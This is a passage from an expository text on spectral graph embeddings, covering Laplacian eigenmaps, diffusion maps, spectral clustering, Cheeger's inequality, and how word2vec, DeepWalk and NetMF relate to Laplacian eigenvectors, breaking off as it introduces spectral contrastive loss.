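The equation in the third step comes from minimising the Dirichlet energy $y^\top L y$, where $y_i$ is a single coordinate assigned to point $i$. Minimising this energy keeps connected points close together. As before, the problem needs a constraint to keep the points apart, and Belkin and Niyogi impose two conditions. The first, $y^\top D y = 1$, fixes the overall scale and gives well-connected points more weight. The second, $y^\top D \mathbf{1} = 0$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones, rules out the constant pattern.

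At a minimum under the scale constraint, the gradient of $y^\top L y$ must be a multiple of the gradient of $y^\top D y$. This gives

$$2Ly = \lambda \cdot 2Dy, \qquad\text{or}\qquad Ly = \lambda D y .$$

Multiplying both sides by $y^\top$ shows that the energy of a solution is $\lambda$, so the best single coordinate is the solution with the smallest non-zero $\lambda$. For several coordinates, we make each one a column of a matrix $Y$ and also require that $Y^\top D Y$ be the identity matrix. Without this condition, every column would equal the best one and the data would collapse onto a line.

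Dividing $Lf = \lambda Df$ by the degrees gives $(I - P)f = \lambda f$, so the solutions are the eigenvectors of the random-walk matrix $P$, with eigenvalues $1 - \lambda$. The constraint gives every coordinate the same spread, so unlike the arrangement in Park and colleagues' theorem, an eigenmap doesn't make smoother patterns larger.

Belkin and Niyogi tested the method on 2,000 random points from a "swiss roll", a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions. The eigenmap unrolled the sheet and kept neighbours together, but didn't preserve distances. With few neighbours per point, the choice of $\varepsilon$ made little difference. With more neighbours, a smaller $\varepsilon$ seemed to work better, because it reduces the weight of edges that connect one layer of the roll to the next. Belkin and Niyogi also mapped the 300 most frequent words in a corpus of about a million words, describing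 each by how often every other word came just before or just after it. In the map, infinitives, prepositions and auxiliary verbs fell in separate regions.

The coordinates need not correspond to separate properties of the data. The second can be a curved function of the first, as in the horseshoe, and on a long, thin sheet it can repeat information already in the first.

### From the graph to the manifold

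The nodes in an eigenmap are a sample of the possible data, and a different sample would give a different graph. The coordinates are therefore meaningful only if they converge as the sample grows. They should converge to the eigenfunctions of the Laplace–Beltrami operator, the counterpart of the graph Laplacian for smooth functions on a manifold. On a circle, this operator is minus the second derivative with respect to the angle. Its eigenfunctions are sines and cosines, and its eigenvalues are 0, 1, 4, 9 and so on.

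The ring from the previous section is a simple example of this convergence. Dividing its Laplacian eigenvalues by $(2\pi/n)^2$ makes them comparable to the circle's, which are 1, 4 and 9 for the first three pairs. With seven nodes, the ring's values are 0.93, 3.03 and 4.72. With 70 nodes, they are 1.00, 3.99 and 8.95. The eigenvalue for the smoothest pattern is close even on the small ring, while patterns that oscillate faster need more nodes.

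For a general manifold, the argument uses heat. Heat that starts at one point of a manifold spreads, after a short time $\tau$, into a narrow bell shape with height proportional to $e^{-\text{distance}^2/4\tau}$. If $f$ is the starting temperature, its rate of change gives the Laplace–Beltrami operator:

$$\Delta f(x) \approx \frac{1}{\tau}\Big(f(x) - \text{the bell-weighted average of } f \text{ around } x\Big).$$

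Replacing the average over the manifold with an average over the sampled points gives a graph Laplacian with heat-kernel weights and $\varepsilon = 4\tau$, which is why Belkin and Niyogi chose those weights. They assumed the points were evenly sampled and did not prove convergence.

Convergence proofs require the neighbourhoods to shrink as the number of points grows, but slowly enough that each still contains many points. Early results covered the effect of the graph Laplacian on a fixed smooth function. *Distributional Convergence of the Empirical Laplacians with Integral Kernels on Domains* (2025) credits important ones to Giné and Koltchinskii in 2006. Eigenvectors need a further argument because they change with the sample. Calder and García Trillos (2019), in *Improved spectral convergence rates for graph Laplacians on epsilon-graphs and k-NN graphs*, proved that eigenvalues and eigenvectors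 converge at the same rate as the Laplacian of a fixed function, for both fixed-radius and nearest-neighbour graphs. For evenly sampled data, *First-order asymptotic expansions for spectral convergence of normalized graph Laplacians* (2026) adds the limiting distribution of the errors.

The guaranteed convergence rates are slow in high dimensions. *Minimax Rates for the Estimation of Eigenpairs of Weighted Laplace-Beltrami Operators* (2025) collects results that include an eigenvector error bound of order $(\log n / n)^{1/(d+4)}$, where $n$ is the number of points and $d$ the dimension of the manifold. If we ignore the logarithm, halving this bound takes 64 times as many points on a two-dimensional surface and 16,384 times as many in ten dimensions.

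Von Luxburg reports that spectral clustering with $L$ alone can fail to converge or can separate a single point from all the others, whereas the degree-corrected versions converge under mild conditions. These problems come from eigenvectors of $L$ whose eigenvalues are close to or above the smallest degree in the graph, because these eigenvectors are almost zero at every node but one. In her example of 200 points in four clusters, the eigenvalues of three informative eigenvectors were safely below that limit when the similarity function was narrow, but only one was when the function was five times as wide.

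### Diffusion maps

An eigenmap gives its coordinates equal weight. *Diffusion maps* (Coifman and Lafon, 2006) scales them using a $t$-step random walk on the graph.

Let $p_t(x,u)$ be the probability that a walker who starts at $x$ is at $u$ after $t$ steps. Two starting points are close if walkers from them end up in much the same places. The diffusion distance $D_t$ measures this:

$$D_t(x,y)^2 = \sum_u \frac{\big(p_t(x,u) - p_t(y,u)\big)^2}{\pi(u)} .$$

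Here $\pi(u)$ is the share of time the walker spends at $u$ in the long run, which is $u$'s degree divided by the sum of all degrees. Dividing by $\pi(u)$ keeps high-degree nodes from dominating the distance. The diffusion distance is small when many short paths connect $x$ and $y$. A single accidental edge can greatly shorten the shortest path between two points but has much less effect on the diffusion distance.

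The eigenvectors make this distance easy to compute. If $P\psi_k = \mu_k \psi_k$, then applying $P$ again gives $P^2\psi_k = \mu_k^2\psi_k$, and after $t$ steps the factor is $\mu_k^t$. The eigenvectors can be scaled so that $\sum_u \pi(u)\psi_k(u)\psi_l(u)$ is 1 when $k = l$ and 0 otherwise. The probabilities then have the expansion

$$p_t(x,u) = \sum_k \mu_k^t\, \psi_k(x)\,\psi_k(u)\,\pi(u).$$

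Putting this into the definition of $D_t$ and summing over $u$ removes all the cross terms and leaves

$$D_t(x,y)^2 = \sum_{k \ge 2} \mu_k^{2t}\,\big(\psi_k(x) - \psi_k(y)\big)^2 .$$

The constant eigenvector drops out because it has the same value at $x$ and $y$. The formula is the ordinary squared distance between points whose coordinates, $\mu_k^t\psi_k$, form the diffusion map. The map's spectral filter is $\mu_k^t$, so a longer walk leaves fewer visible patterns.

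The weekday ring shows both the filter and a complication with negative eigenvalues.

| Waves round the week | $\mu$ if the walker always moves | $\mu$ if the walker stays put half the time | Second walker's filter after four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.623 | 0.812 | 0.434 |
| 2 | −0.223 | 0.389 | 0.023 |
| 3 | −0.901 | 0.050 | 0.000006 |

If the random walk sometimes stays put, the calendar circle is about twice as wide as the next circle after one step and 19 times as wide after four. If the walk always moves, the most jagged pattern lasts longest, because its values on neighbouring days are nearly opposite and each step almost reverses it instead of flattening it. Smoothness no longer determines which pattern dominates. Giving every pair of points a heat-kernel weight, including each point with itself, avoids this problem because $P$ then has no negative eigenvalues.

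The number of steps also sets the scale at which groups appear. Coifman and Lafon generated 900 points in three clusters. After 8 steps, the transition probabilities formed three separate blocks. After 64 steps, the two closest clusters had merged, and after 1,024 steps, the probabilities no longer depended on the starting point.

Other filters suit other definitions of distance. The commute time between two nodes is the average time a walker takes to go from one to the other and back. Its square root is proportional to the distance between the nodes in an embedding that divides each eigenvector of $L$ by the square root of its eigenvalue. On the weekday ring, this scaling makes the calendar circle 1.8 times as wide as the next one.

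### Removing the effect of uneven sampling

Real data rarely cover a manifold evenly. If a dataset has many photographs from one camera angle and few from another, a random walk drifts towards the densely sampled region, and the eigenvectors reflect the sampling density as well as the manifold's shape.

Coifman and Lafon correct the weights before they build the walk. They first estimate the density at each point as the sum of its similarities to all points, $q(x) = \sum_y k(x,y)$, where $k$ is the heat-kernel weight. They then replace each weight with

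$$k^{(\alpha)}(x,y) = \frac{k(x,y)}{q(x)^\alpha\, q(y)^\alpha}$$

and divide each row by its total to get new transition probabilities. The number $\alpha$ controls the strength of the correction.

With $\alpha = 1$, the density cancels. A region with three times as many points contributes three times as many terms to any average, but each term has a third of the weight. The factor $q(x)$ is the same throughout a row, so it disappears when the row is divided by its total. As the kernel narrows and the sample grows, the walk approaches the Laplace–Beltrami operator regardless of the density. With $\alpha = 0$, there is no correction, and the limit has an extra term that depends on the density. The value $\alpha = \tfrac12$ suits data from a randomly fluctuating physical system, where the density carries information about the system's energy.

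Coifman and Lafon placed points unevenly along three closed curves in space and shuffled them. With $\alpha = 1$, the first two informative eigenvectors mapped each curve to a perfect circle, with the points in order and correctly spaced. With $\alpha = 0$, the loops tended to have corners where the points were dense. Uneven sampling can therefore distort a loop even when the underlying concepts form a perfect ring.

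### From normalised cuts to an eigenvector

Spectral clustering uses the same eigenvectors to divide a graph into groups. To split the nodes into two sets $S$ and $T$, one could minimise the cut, the total weight of the edges between them. In practice, this often separates one weakly connected node from everything else. Shi and Malik, who worked on dividing images into regions, avoided this by also counting the volume of each set, the sum of its nodes' degrees. Their normalised cut is

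$$\mathrm{Ncut}(S,T) = \mathrm{cut}(S,T)\left(\frac{1}{\mathrm{vol}(S)} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{vol}(T)}\right).$$

For two triangles joined by one edge, the cut between them is 1 and each triangle has volume 7, so the normalised cut is 1/7 + 1/7 = 2/7, or about 0.286. In the long run, a random walker in either triangle has a 1 in 7 chance of crossing to the other at the next step, and the normalised cut is the sum of these two probabilities.

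Finding the best normalised cut is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves it efficiently on every large graph. Von Luxburg's tutorial derives the usual way round this. Write $a$ and $b$ for the volumes of $S$ and $T$, and give every node in $S$ the value $\sqrt{b/a}$ and every node in $T$ the value $-\sqrt{a/b}$. Only edges between the sets contribute energy, so

$$f^\top L f = \mathrm{cut}(S,T)\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{b}{a}} + \sqrt{\tfrac{a}{b}}\right)^2 = (a+b)\,\mathrm{Ncut}(S,T).$$

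The same values satisfy $f^\top D f = a + b$ and $f^\top D\mathbf{1} = 0$. The best normalised cut therefore minimises $f^\top L f / f^\top D f$ over patterns of this two-valued form. The relaxation allows $f$ to take any real values that satisfy $f^\top D\mathbf{1} = 0$. This is the minimisation that Belkin and Niyogi solved, and its answer is again the second solution of $Lf = \lambda D f$. They conclude that clustering and finding coordinates that preserve neighbourhoods lead to the same solution.

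For the two triangles, the relaxed minimum is $\lambda_2 = (11 - \sqrt{73})/12$, or 0.205. It is below 0.286 because the relaxation allows more patterns. The minimizing pattern is almost the same as the one for $L$, with 0.59 in place of 0.56 at the joined nodes. Splitting it at zero recovers the two groups.

To find $k$ groups, spectral clustering takes the first $k$ eigenvectors and uses each node's entries as its coordinates in $k$ dimensions. It then clusters these points, usually with $k$-means, which repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ centres and moves the centres until the assignments stop changing. Shi and Malik use the eigenvectors of $L_{\mathrm{rw}}$. Ng, Jordan and Weiss use those of $L_{\mathrm{sym}}$, which have an extra factor of the square root of the degree, and rescale each node's point to length 1 to remove that factor. Von Luxburg prefers $L_{\mathrm{rw}}$,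 since rescaling can magnify noise at nodes with very low degree.

### What Cheeger's inequality guarantees

Converting the real values back into groups can produce a poor partition. Von Luxburg gives the example of a ladder with no rungs in its left half. If the ladder has 20 columns and 40 nodes, separating the left half from the right cuts only two edges. But the second eigenvector of $L$ is positive on one rail and negative on the other, so splitting at zero cuts all ten rungs. The ratio between the two cuts grows without limit as the ladder gets longer, and von Luxburg concludes that the relaxation offers no guarantee of quality. *Lecture Notes on Spectral Graph Methods* (2016) recommends her tutorial but warns that some of its claims about such guarantees are incorrect.

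Cheeger's inequality does provide a guarantee, although a loose one. It concerns the Cheeger constant $h$, the smallest value over all splits of the cut divided by the smaller of the two volumes. If $\lambda_2$ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of $Lf = \lambda Df$ on a connected graph, then

$$\frac{\lambda_2}{2} \le h \le \sqrt{2\lambda_2}.$$

The left half follows from the relaxation. The best normalised cut is at least $\lambda_2$, and it is at most $2h$ because neither volume is smaller than the minimum, so a graph with a large $\lambda_2$ has no good split. The proof of the right half gives a procedure for finding a split. The procedure sorts the nodes by their values in the second eigenvector, tries a split at every point in the order, and keeps the best. The value of that split is at most $\sqrt{2\lambda_2}$, which is at most $2\sqrt h$. If $h$ is 0.01, this sweep will find a split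 with a value of 0.2 or less.

For the two triangles, $h$ is 1/7 (0.143), and the inequality bounds it between 0.102 and 0.640. Trying every split also helps on the ladder. The eigenvector is largest at the free end of each rail, so one split separates a loose strand of ten nodes by cutting one edge. This split scores 0.13 on the measure von Luxburg uses there, which is the cut times the sum of the reciprocals of the group sizes. The split between left and right, which she calls ideal, scores 0.20, and the split at zero scores 1.

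A graph can have a good split without having real clusters. A ring of 100 nodes has $h = 0.02$ because cutting two opposite edges divides it in half, but any two opposite edges would work equally well. The inequality also covers only the best division into two, so it gives no information about the accuracy of the other coordinates in a spectral embedding.

### Eigenvectors by design

With all these methods, the coordinates match the eigenvectors because a program computes them from a matrix the analyst built, and any clustering program uses them because the analyst passes them on. The open question is whether the analyst chose a good graph. Belkin and Goldsmith mapped words this way in *Using eigenvectors of the bigram graph to infer morpheme identity* and acknowledged that building the graph involves "many linguistic and practical choices". They tried joining each word to its 5, 10, 20 or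 50 nearest neighbours and used 20 for their published maps.

A network trained to predict the next word is given no such graph, and its training does not explicitly compute eigenvectors. If its principal components still align with the eigenvectors of a concept graph, an explanation must identify where in the training data the edges come from, why the network favours smooth patterns, and what replaces the constraint that stops an eigenmap from collapsing to a point.

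## Word and node embeddings trained on walks through a graph

In 2002, Belkin and Goldsmith published maps of words that they made with Laplacian eigenvectors, using only word order. They took the 1,000 most frequent words in a million-word sample of American English and counted how often every other word came immediately before each one. They then built a graph by connecting words with similar counts. "Be" and "do" can be neighbours in this graph even if they never appear side by side, because words like "to" often precede both. A second graph used the words that come immediately after.

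The two smoothest informative eigenvectors of the first graph spread the words over a rough diamond. The bottom corner held mostly infinitives ("be", "make"), the left corner past-tense and other finite verbs ("was", "had"), and the right corner mostly nouns. The top corner was mixed and included the prepositions. In French, when the leading eigenvector of one graph was plotted against that of the other, feminine singular nouns, masculine singular nouns and plural nouns fell into separate stripes.

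Belkin and Goldsmith also measured how tightly words with the same ending cluster, after merging words whose stems take the same set of endings. On a map one unit wide, the 26 groups ending in "-ed" lay 0.05 from their common centre on average. The 19 groups ending in "-s", which marks both plural nouns and verbs, lay 0.27 from theirs. This supports the idea that the map reflects grammar, although Belkin and Goldsmith chose their cut-off between tight and loose clusters after seeing the results.

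Later programs learn word vectors simply by predicting nearby words, yet a series of mathematical results connects their vectors to Laplacian eigenvectors too.

### Skip-gram with negative sampling

Skip-gram, which Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013 with the program word2vec, learns to predict a word's context, which is the words up to $T$ positions away on either side, where $T$ is the window size. Each word $i$ has two vectors, $w_i$ for when it is the centre word and $c_i$ for when it is part of a context.

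Predicting one word out of a whole vocabulary is slow, so negative sampling replaces this with a yes-or-no question. For every real pair of a word and a context word, the program makes $b$ fake pairs by drawing context words at random. It then treats

$$\sigma(w_i \cdot c_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w_i\cdot c_j}}$$

as the probability that the pair $(i,j)$ is real. Training adjusts the vectors to raise this number for real pairs and lower it for fake ones.

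With real pairs alone, the program could give every word the same vector and keep making it longer. The fake pairs prevent this, much as the spread constraint prevents a Laplacian eigenmap from placing every node at the same point.

### The matrix behind the word vectors

In 2014, Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what the products $w_i \cdot c_j$ should be once training has finished. Suppose the pair $(i,j)$ occurs $n_{ij}$ times among $N$ pairs, and that $i$ and $j$ occur $n_i$ and $n_j$ times in total. The program will then draw $(i,j)$ as a fake pair about $b\,n_i n_j/N$ times. Writing $x$ for $w_i \cdot c_j$, the part of the objective that depends on this pair is

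$$n_{ij}\log\sigma(x) + b\,\frac{n_i n_j}{N}\log\sigma(-x).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $n_{ij}\,\sigma(-x) = b\,(n_i n_j/N)\,\sigma(x)$. Since $\sigma(x)/\sigma(-x) = e^x$, the best value is

$$w_i \cdot c_j = \log\frac{n_{ij}N}{n_i n_j} - \log b .$$

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words, the logarithm of how many times more often they occur together than chance predicts. If chance predicts 10 joint occurrences and the text has 30, the PMI is $\log 3$, or 1.10. With five fake pairs per real one, the target for the product is $1.10 - \log 5 = -0.51$. The shift of $\log b$ is the same for every pair, so on a ring it affects only the constant pattern.

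The matrix $M^\star$ that Karkada and colleagues use is close to PMI for pairs that co-occur about as often as chance predicts. For a pair that occurs twice as often as chance predicts, $M^\star$ is 0.67 and PMI is 0.69. For a pair that never occurs, $M^\star$ is −2, its minimum, while PMI is minus infinity.

The derivation assumes that every product can take its best value independently of the others, which in general requires about as many dimensions as there are words. With fewer dimensions, the products generally can't all take their best values. *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) describes the result as approximately a weighted least-squares fit to the shifted PMI matrix, with more weight on pairs that occur often. Levy and Goldberg also assume that the program draws fake contexts in proportion to their frequency, although word2vec uses frequency to the power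 ¾.

The vectors were tested on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533. With one fake pair per real pair, they fell short of the best possible value of the objective by 31.4% in 100 dimensions and 7.4% in 1,000. The formula is therefore a reasonable approximation at 1,000 dimensions, which is still far fewer than the number of words, but a poor one at 100.

The products of the word and context vectors also don't determine the geometry of the word vectors. Stretching all the word vectors along one axis and shrinking the context vectors along it to match leaves every product the same, but it can change the principal components of the word vectors. The usual choice is to split the matrix evenly between the two sets, which gives the same square-root filter as the theory Karkada and colleagues use, with any minus sign on an eigenvalue ignored. Levy and Goldberg argue for an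 even split because skip-gram treats the two sets of vectors alike, but the objective doesn't require one.

### Random walks in place of sentences

The graph that produced the word order in text is hidden, but *DeepWalk* (Perozzi, Al-Rfou and Skiena, 2014) applied skip-gram to known graphs, such as networks of friends. The program starts at a node, moves repeatedly to a random neighbour, and records the nodes it visits. On the weekday ring, a walk might be "Tuesday, Wednesday, Tuesday, Monday, Sunday". The program treats each walk as a sentence and each node as a word. In the main experiments, it made 80 walks from every node and learned 128-dimensional vectors with a window of 10.

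Perozzi and colleagues suggest that ordinary language modelling may be "sampling from an unobservable language graph". On this view, a sentence would be a walk through a concept graph, though a purposeful one.

A plain random walk gives the researcher little control over which nodes end up in the same window. Grover and Leskovec (2016), in *node2vec*, therefore made each step depend on the previous one. When the walker has just moved from node $s$ to node $u$, the relative chances of its next moves on an unweighted graph are

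- $1/p$ for going back to $s$
- 1 for moving to a neighbour of $u$ that is also a neighbour of $s$
- $1/q$ for moving to any other neighbour of $u$

A large $p$ makes the walker less likely to turn back. A large $q$ keeps it near where it has been, while a small $q$ pushes it outwards. With $p = q = 1$, the walk is the same as DeepWalk's. On a ring of 12 nodes, a node's two neighbours have no edge between them, so the walker turns back with probability $q/(p+q)$. Setting $p = 4$ and $q = 1$ lowers this from one half to one fifth, so the walker goes further in one direction before turning and each window covers more of the ring.

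Grover and Leskovec wanted to capture two kinds of similarity. Walks that travel far help to identify nodes in the same community. Walks that stay close, they argue, give similar vectors to nodes with similar roles, such as the hubs of two separate communities. The Laplacian prediction does not account for the second kind, since its smoothest patterns keep separate communities apart. It is also hard to see how the training objective would produce it for distant hubs, because the model predicts which particular nodes appear nearby, and two such hubs may have none in common.

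### The window as a spectral filter

For a known graph, the co-occurrence counts no longer have to come from sampling. Qiu, Dong and colleagues (2017), in *Network Embedding as Matrix Factorization*, calculated what they would be if the walks were infinitely long. In the long run, the walker is at node $i$ for a share $d_i/\mathrm{vol}$ of the time, where $\mathrm{vol}$ is the sum of all degrees. The chance of being at $j$ exactly $r$ steps later is $(P^r)_{ij}$. Averaging over $r = 1$ to $T$ gives the share of pairs that are $(i,j)$, and dividing by the shares of $i$ and $j$ gives the ratio inside the PMI. DeepWalk with negative sampling therefore factorises

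$$\log\!\left(\mathrm{vol}\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_{r=1}^{T}P^r\,D^{-1}\right) - \log b ,$$

where the logarithm applies to each entry separately.

The proof requires an undirected, connected graph that isn't bipartite, meaning that its nodes can't be split into two sets with edges only between the sets. It also relies on Levy and Goldberg's assumption about dimensions. The original DeepWalk used hierarchical softmax, a shortcut that approximates the full softmax prediction, instead of negative sampling. *Comprehend DeepWalk as Matrix Factorization* (2015) derives matrices for both negative sampling and the full softmax.

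If we ignore the logarithm, the window acts as a spectral filter. When $P$ has an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the average of $P, P^2, \dots, P^T$ has the same eigenvector with eigenvalue

$$f(\lambda) = \frac{\lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots + \lambda^T}{T}.$$

On a ring of 12 nodes, a wave that goes round $k$ times has eigenvalue $\lambda = \cos(2\pi k/12)$. For a window of 5, the first five powers of $\lambda$ for the slowest pair ($k = 1$) are 0.866, 0.750, 0.650, 0.563 and 0.487, which average 0.663. The table also lists the eigenvalues after the logarithm, which include one fake pair for each real pair.

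| Waves round the ring | $\lambda$ | After the window, $f(\lambda)$ | After the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pair) | 0.866 | 0.663 | 2.74 |
| 2 (pair) | 0.500 | 0.194 | 1.61 |
| 3 (pair) | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 4 (pair) | −0.500 | −0.069 | −0.49 |
| 5 (pair) | −0.866 | −0.138 | −0.89 |
| 6 (alternating) | −1 | −0.200 | −0.99 |

The window favours the slowest pair, as the prediction requires. With an even split and no logarithm, that pair's circle would be 1.85 times as wide as the next pair's. But the most jagged pattern, which alternates between 1 and −1, also remains. The ring is bipartite, so a walker on an even-numbered node is always on an odd-numbered node one, three or five steps later. This window contains three odd steps and two even ones, which leaves the alternating pattern with a weight of −0.2. With a window of 6, the pattern would vanish.

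Negative eigenvalues matter because a node's word vector and context vector can point in opposite directions. The best approximation in few dimensions keeps the eigenvalues with the largest absolute values. Before the logarithm is taken, the alternating pattern would therefore rank just ahead of the second pair. Grover and Leskovec's formula uses one vector per node for both roles, so its dot products can't reproduce a negative eigenvalue.

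(A bipartite ring falls outside the conditions of the proof, but the long-run counts on it still settle to the same values.)

The filter's strength depends on the window's size relative to the graph. On a ring of 101 nodes, a window of 10 gives the slowest pair of eigenvectors a weight of 0.99 and the next pair 0.96, so their circles would be almost equally wide before the logarithm. Ten steps of a walk stay near the starting node, so they give little information about the shape of the whole ring.

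The formula also weights every distance in the window equally. *Matrix Factorization using Window Sampling and Negative Sampling for Improved Word Representations* (2016) explains that skip-gram instead draws a new window size between 1 and the maximum for each word, so near neighbours count more. With a maximum of 5, distances 1 to 5 have relative weights 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The values on the 12-node ring change to 0.726 for the first pair, 0.269 for the second and −0.2 for the alternating pattern. The second circle becomes larger relative to the first, but the eigenvectors stay the same.

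### Why the logarithm matters on irregular graphs

For a ring, each entry of the matrix before the logarithm depends only on the distance between the two nodes. The same is true after the logarithm, so by the theorem of Karkada and colleagues the eigenvectors are still sine and cosine waves. This also holds for node2vec with any $p$ and $q$, because its walk follows the same rules at every position on the ring.

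The filter does change. On the 12-node ring with a window of 5, opposite nodes are six steps apart and never occur together, so their entry is the logarithm of zero. NetMF, the method that Qiu and colleagues built from their formula, avoids this by replacing every number below 1 with 1 before taking the logarithm. In the last column of the table above, which includes this clipping, the slowest circle is now only 1.31 times as wide as the next, but the second pair is well ahead of the alternating pattern.

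Most graphs lack a ring's symmetry, so the logarithm usually mixes patterns that the filter had kept separate. For small $x$, $\log(1+x)$ is about $x - x^2/2$, and squaring each entry of a matrix multiplies its eigenvectors together node by node. On a ring, these products recombine into waves of other frequencies, but on an irregular graph the product of two eigenvectors usually isn't an eigenvector.

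The two triangles joined by an edge show the effect. In the eigenvector of $P$ that separates them, each joined node has 0.59 times the value of the outer nodes in its triangle. With a window of 3, the ratio is 0.64 before the logarithm, because the factor $D^{-1}$ already changes the eigenvectors when degrees differ. After the logarithm, the ratio is 0.50, or 0.72 with NetMF's clipping. The logarithm changes the exact coordinates in this example, but their sign still identifies the triangle in every version.

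### Very long windows

The logarithm has less effect as the window grows. Chanpuriya and Musco (2020), in *InfiniteWalk*, showed that in the limit the matrix becomes a simple function of the Laplacian. For every eigenvalue $\lambda$ strictly between −1 and 1, the sum $\lambda + \lambda^2 + \lambda^3 + \dots$ approaches

$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} = \frac{1}{1-\lambda} - 1 .$$

Here $1-\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of $L_{\mathrm{sym}}$, and replacing each non-zero eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix with its reciprocal gives the matrix's pseudo-inverse, written $L_{\mathrm{sym}}^+$. As $T$ grows, co-occurrence ratios approach 1 and their logarithms approach 0, so Chanpuriya and Musco multiply the PMI matrix by $T$ to keep it from vanishing. The limit is

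$$M_\infty = J + \mathrm{vol}\cdot D^{-1/2}\left(L_{\mathrm{sym}}^+ - I\right)D^{-1/2},$$

where every entry of $J$ is 1. Apart from scale, a diagonal matrix and a correction of rank at most three, this is the pseudo-inverse of $L$ itself. Factorising that pseudo-inverse evenly gives the commute-time embedding.

The result assumes infinitely long walks on an undirected, connected graph that isn't bipartite, and one fake pair per real pair. The 12-node ring is bipartite, and the sum for its alternating pattern is −1 for odd windows and 0 for even ones, so it has no limit as the window grows. The weekday ring has an odd number of nodes, so it isn't bipartite and its sums converge. Its three eigenvector pairs get the values 1.66, −0.18 and −0.47, and the largest belongs to the calendar circle.

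The logarithm is needed again at ordinary window sizes. Chanpuriya and Musco approximate the PMI matrix by taking $\log(1 + m/T)$ for each entry $m$ of $M_\infty$, clipping $1 + m/T$ where it isn't positive. On three real networks, the error was between 0.1% and 4.2% of the size of the true matrix for a window of 10, and between 136% and 259% for a window of 1.

The approximation works when a walk's position soon becomes nearly independent of its starting node. How soon this happens depends on the second-largest eigenvalue of $P$, which was between 0.50 and 0.80 in the three networks. On the ring of 101 nodes it is 0.998, and its tenth power is still 0.98, so a window of 10 that is long for a dense social network is short for a long ring.

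### Node classification as a test

If DeepWalk is an indirect way of factorising a known matrix, factorising that matrix directly should give vectors at least as useful. Qiu and colleagues tested this on four networks. BlogCatalog links 10,312 bloggers, labelled by their interests, and Flickr links 80,513 users of a photo site, labelled by the groups they belong to. The third network links 3,890 human proteins, labelled by biological state, and the fourth links 4,777 words from Wikipedia, labelled by part of speech. They trained a simple classifier on a small share of the labelled nodes to predict the labels from 128-dimensional vectors.

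The scores below are micro-F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of true labels that the classifier finds, pooled over all labels. NetMF and DeepWalk both used a window of 10. The last column gives the scores Perozzi and colleagues first published for DeepWalk.

| Network (share of labels seen) | DeepWalk, run by Qiu and colleagues | NetMF | DeepWalk, original scores |
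|---|---|---|---|
| BlogCatalog (10%) | 29.32 | 38.36 | 36.00 |
| Proteins (10%) | 12.05 | 18.16 | – |
| Wikipedia (10%) | 36.08 | 46.21 | – |
| Flickr (1%) | 26.21 | 29.95 | 32.4 |

Qiu and colleagues attribute NetMF's lead to sampling, since DeepWalk samples a limited number of walks while NetMF uses exact probabilities. This is plausible, because 80 walks of 40 nodes from each blogger in BlogCatalog give only about five observed pairs per matrix entry. But the lead is much less certain when NetMF is compared with the original scores, which come from the same window, number of walks and dimension. NetMF's advantage on BlogCatalog then falls to 2.4 points, and DeepWalk leads on Flickr.

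Even a clear win would be indirect evidence about the geometry. NetMF clips the matrix and gives every entry equal weight, so it can score well without producing DeepWalk's vectors. Levy and Goldberg similarly found that direct factorisation did at least as well as skip-gram on judging word similarity, although it ended up further from the optimum of skip-gram's own objective in most of their comparisons.

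Chanpuriya and Musco used the same kind of test to measure how much the logarithm contributes. Vectors from $M_\infty$ alone scored poorly on BlogCatalog, the proteins and Wikipedia. Restoring the logarithm made them competitive with DeepWalk and close to NetMF. A much cruder change, setting the largest 5% of entries in the pseudo-inverse of $L$ to 1 and the rest to 0, matched NetMF on the proteins and came close on BlogCatalog. Chanpuriya and Musco conclude that the non-linear step is the main advance over classical spectral embedding.

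In the original DeepWalk experiments, Perozzi and colleagues compared DeepWalk with 500 Laplacian eigenvectors on BlogCatalog. DeepWalk scored 36.00 to the eigenvectors' 31.06 when the classifier was trained on 10% of the labels, but the eigenvectors scored slightly higher, 42.62 to 42.00, when it was trained on 90%. The eigenvector embedding had almost four times as many dimensions as DeepWalk's, which may account for part of this result.

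These scores also depend on hundreds of coordinates, many of them far from smooth, while the prediction concerns only the first few. A method could place the main communities exactly where the Laplacian does and still score worse because it misses the finer distinctions among 39 kinds of blogger. The limited number of dimensions in word and node embeddings helps explain why the leading patterns dominate, but this explanation doesn't apply to networks with enough capacity to store every edge separately.

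## Contrastive image models and the graph of augmented images

DeepWalk stores a separate vector for every node, so it has no vector for a node that was missing from its walks. An image model has to produce vectors for photographs that were not in its training data, so it uses a neural network to compute each vector from the pixels. The vectors therefore depend on what the network can compute as well as on the graph.

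Contrastive learning trains such a network without labels. It makes two altered copies, or views, of each photograph, for example by random cropping, colour changes or blurring. The network is trained to give similar vectors to two views of the same photograph and dissimilar vectors to views of different photographs. Without the second requirement, it could give every image the same vector. The fake pairs in skip-gram prevent the same problem.

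To test the result, researchers usually freeze the network and train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, to predict labels from its vectors.

### The augmentation graph

HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, describe this training with a graph whose nodes are all possible views of all possible photographs. If photograph $s$ turns into view $x$ with probability $q(x\,|\,s)$, the edge between views $x$ and $y$ has the weight

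$$A_{xy} = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\,q(x\,|\,s)\,q(y\,|\,s)\,\big],$$

the chance that a random photograph gives $x$ as its first view and $y$ as its second. All the weights add up to 1, and the degree $d_x$ is the chance that a random view is $x$.

A view of a cat and a view of a dog rarely come from the same photograph, so there are few edges between the two classes. Two very different French bulldogs may have no view in common, but a series of intermediate French bulldogs can connect them, even if none of these is in the training data. The graph has to cover all possible photographs because two images in a real training set almost never produce the same view. A graph of the training images alone would have hardly any edges between photographs.

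### The spectral contrastive loss

HaoChen and colleagues train the network $f$, which gives each view a vector of $k$ numbers, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(f) = -2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\cdot f(x^+)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)\cdot f(x^-))^2\big].$$

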